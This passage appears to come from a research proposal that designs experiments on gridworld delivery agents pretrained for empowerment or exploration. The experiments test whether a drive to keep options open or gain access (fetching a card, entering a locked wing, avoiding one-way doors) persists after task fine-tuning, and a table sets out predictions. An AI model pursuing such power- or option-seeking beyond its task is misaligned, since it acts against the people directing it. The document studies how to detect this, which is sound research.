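For option-seeking, the pretraining reward is the empowerment of each cell, which the software can calculate exactly in a small grid. The agent has to deliver the parcel to a desk in a closet behind a one-way door. The episode continues for 100 steps after the delivery without further reward, so the agent gives up every other option by entering the closet, without doing worse at the task.

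All agents first learn during fine-tuning how one-way doors work. The experimenter then places them in a new building and measures how long they wait before going through a one-way door. Waiting outside for 10 steps before a 10-step delivery lowers the return as much as the detour did.

The agent might wait only because it has learned to avoid that kind of door. To check, the experimenter can put the same door in front of a large wing with many rooms and show the agent a map of what is behind it. If the agent waits in order to keep its options open, it should hesitate much less at the wing than at the closet, whereas an aversion to the door itself should make it hesitate equally at both.

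In another version, a second parcel appears later in a random room. The task now rewards staying free to move, so a sensible agent leaves the closet delivery until last, regardless of how it was pretrained.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Leftover tendency | Useful exploration | Lasting drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long fine-tuning, parcel in sight | Detours fade, sooner if they cost more | Few detours in any group once trained | Detours may fade in the practised building |
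| Tour of the archive before the test | Robot still turns into the archive | Robot skips the archive if it is searching for a parcel | Robot picks another unseen room, even with the parcel in sight |
| New building, parcel in sight | Old turns, ending in the storeroom | Direct delivery | Robot fetches the card and enters the locked wing |
| New building, parcel hidden | Old turns, wherever the parcel might be | All groups search and stop when they find it | Robot keeps exploring after finding it |
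| One-way door, no later parcel | Same delay before closet and wing | No delay | Longer delay before the closet than before the wing |
| One-way door, later parcel | Same delay before closet and wing | All groups leave the closet until last | Same as useful exploration |

The predictions for a lasting drive apply only to agents pretrained on exploration or empowerment. If task-only agents enter the empty wing as often as these agents do, the task has probably taught them to use the card whenever they see one, much as Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to collect keys. If the random-reward agents also enter it but the task-only agents don't, the cause is more likely a general effect of long pretraining.

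Suppose only the exploration-pretrained agents enter the wing. The experimenter could resume fine-tuning these agents in that building until they stop entering it, then move them to a building with a different kind of barrier, such as a lift that every group has learned to use for deliveries. If the agents go straight to the parcel there, their earlier exploration was a leftover tendency that fine-tuning had not yet removed. If they take the lift to an unseen floor, and do the same in building after building while the other groups don't, it becomes hard to explain their behaviour as a leftover tendency.
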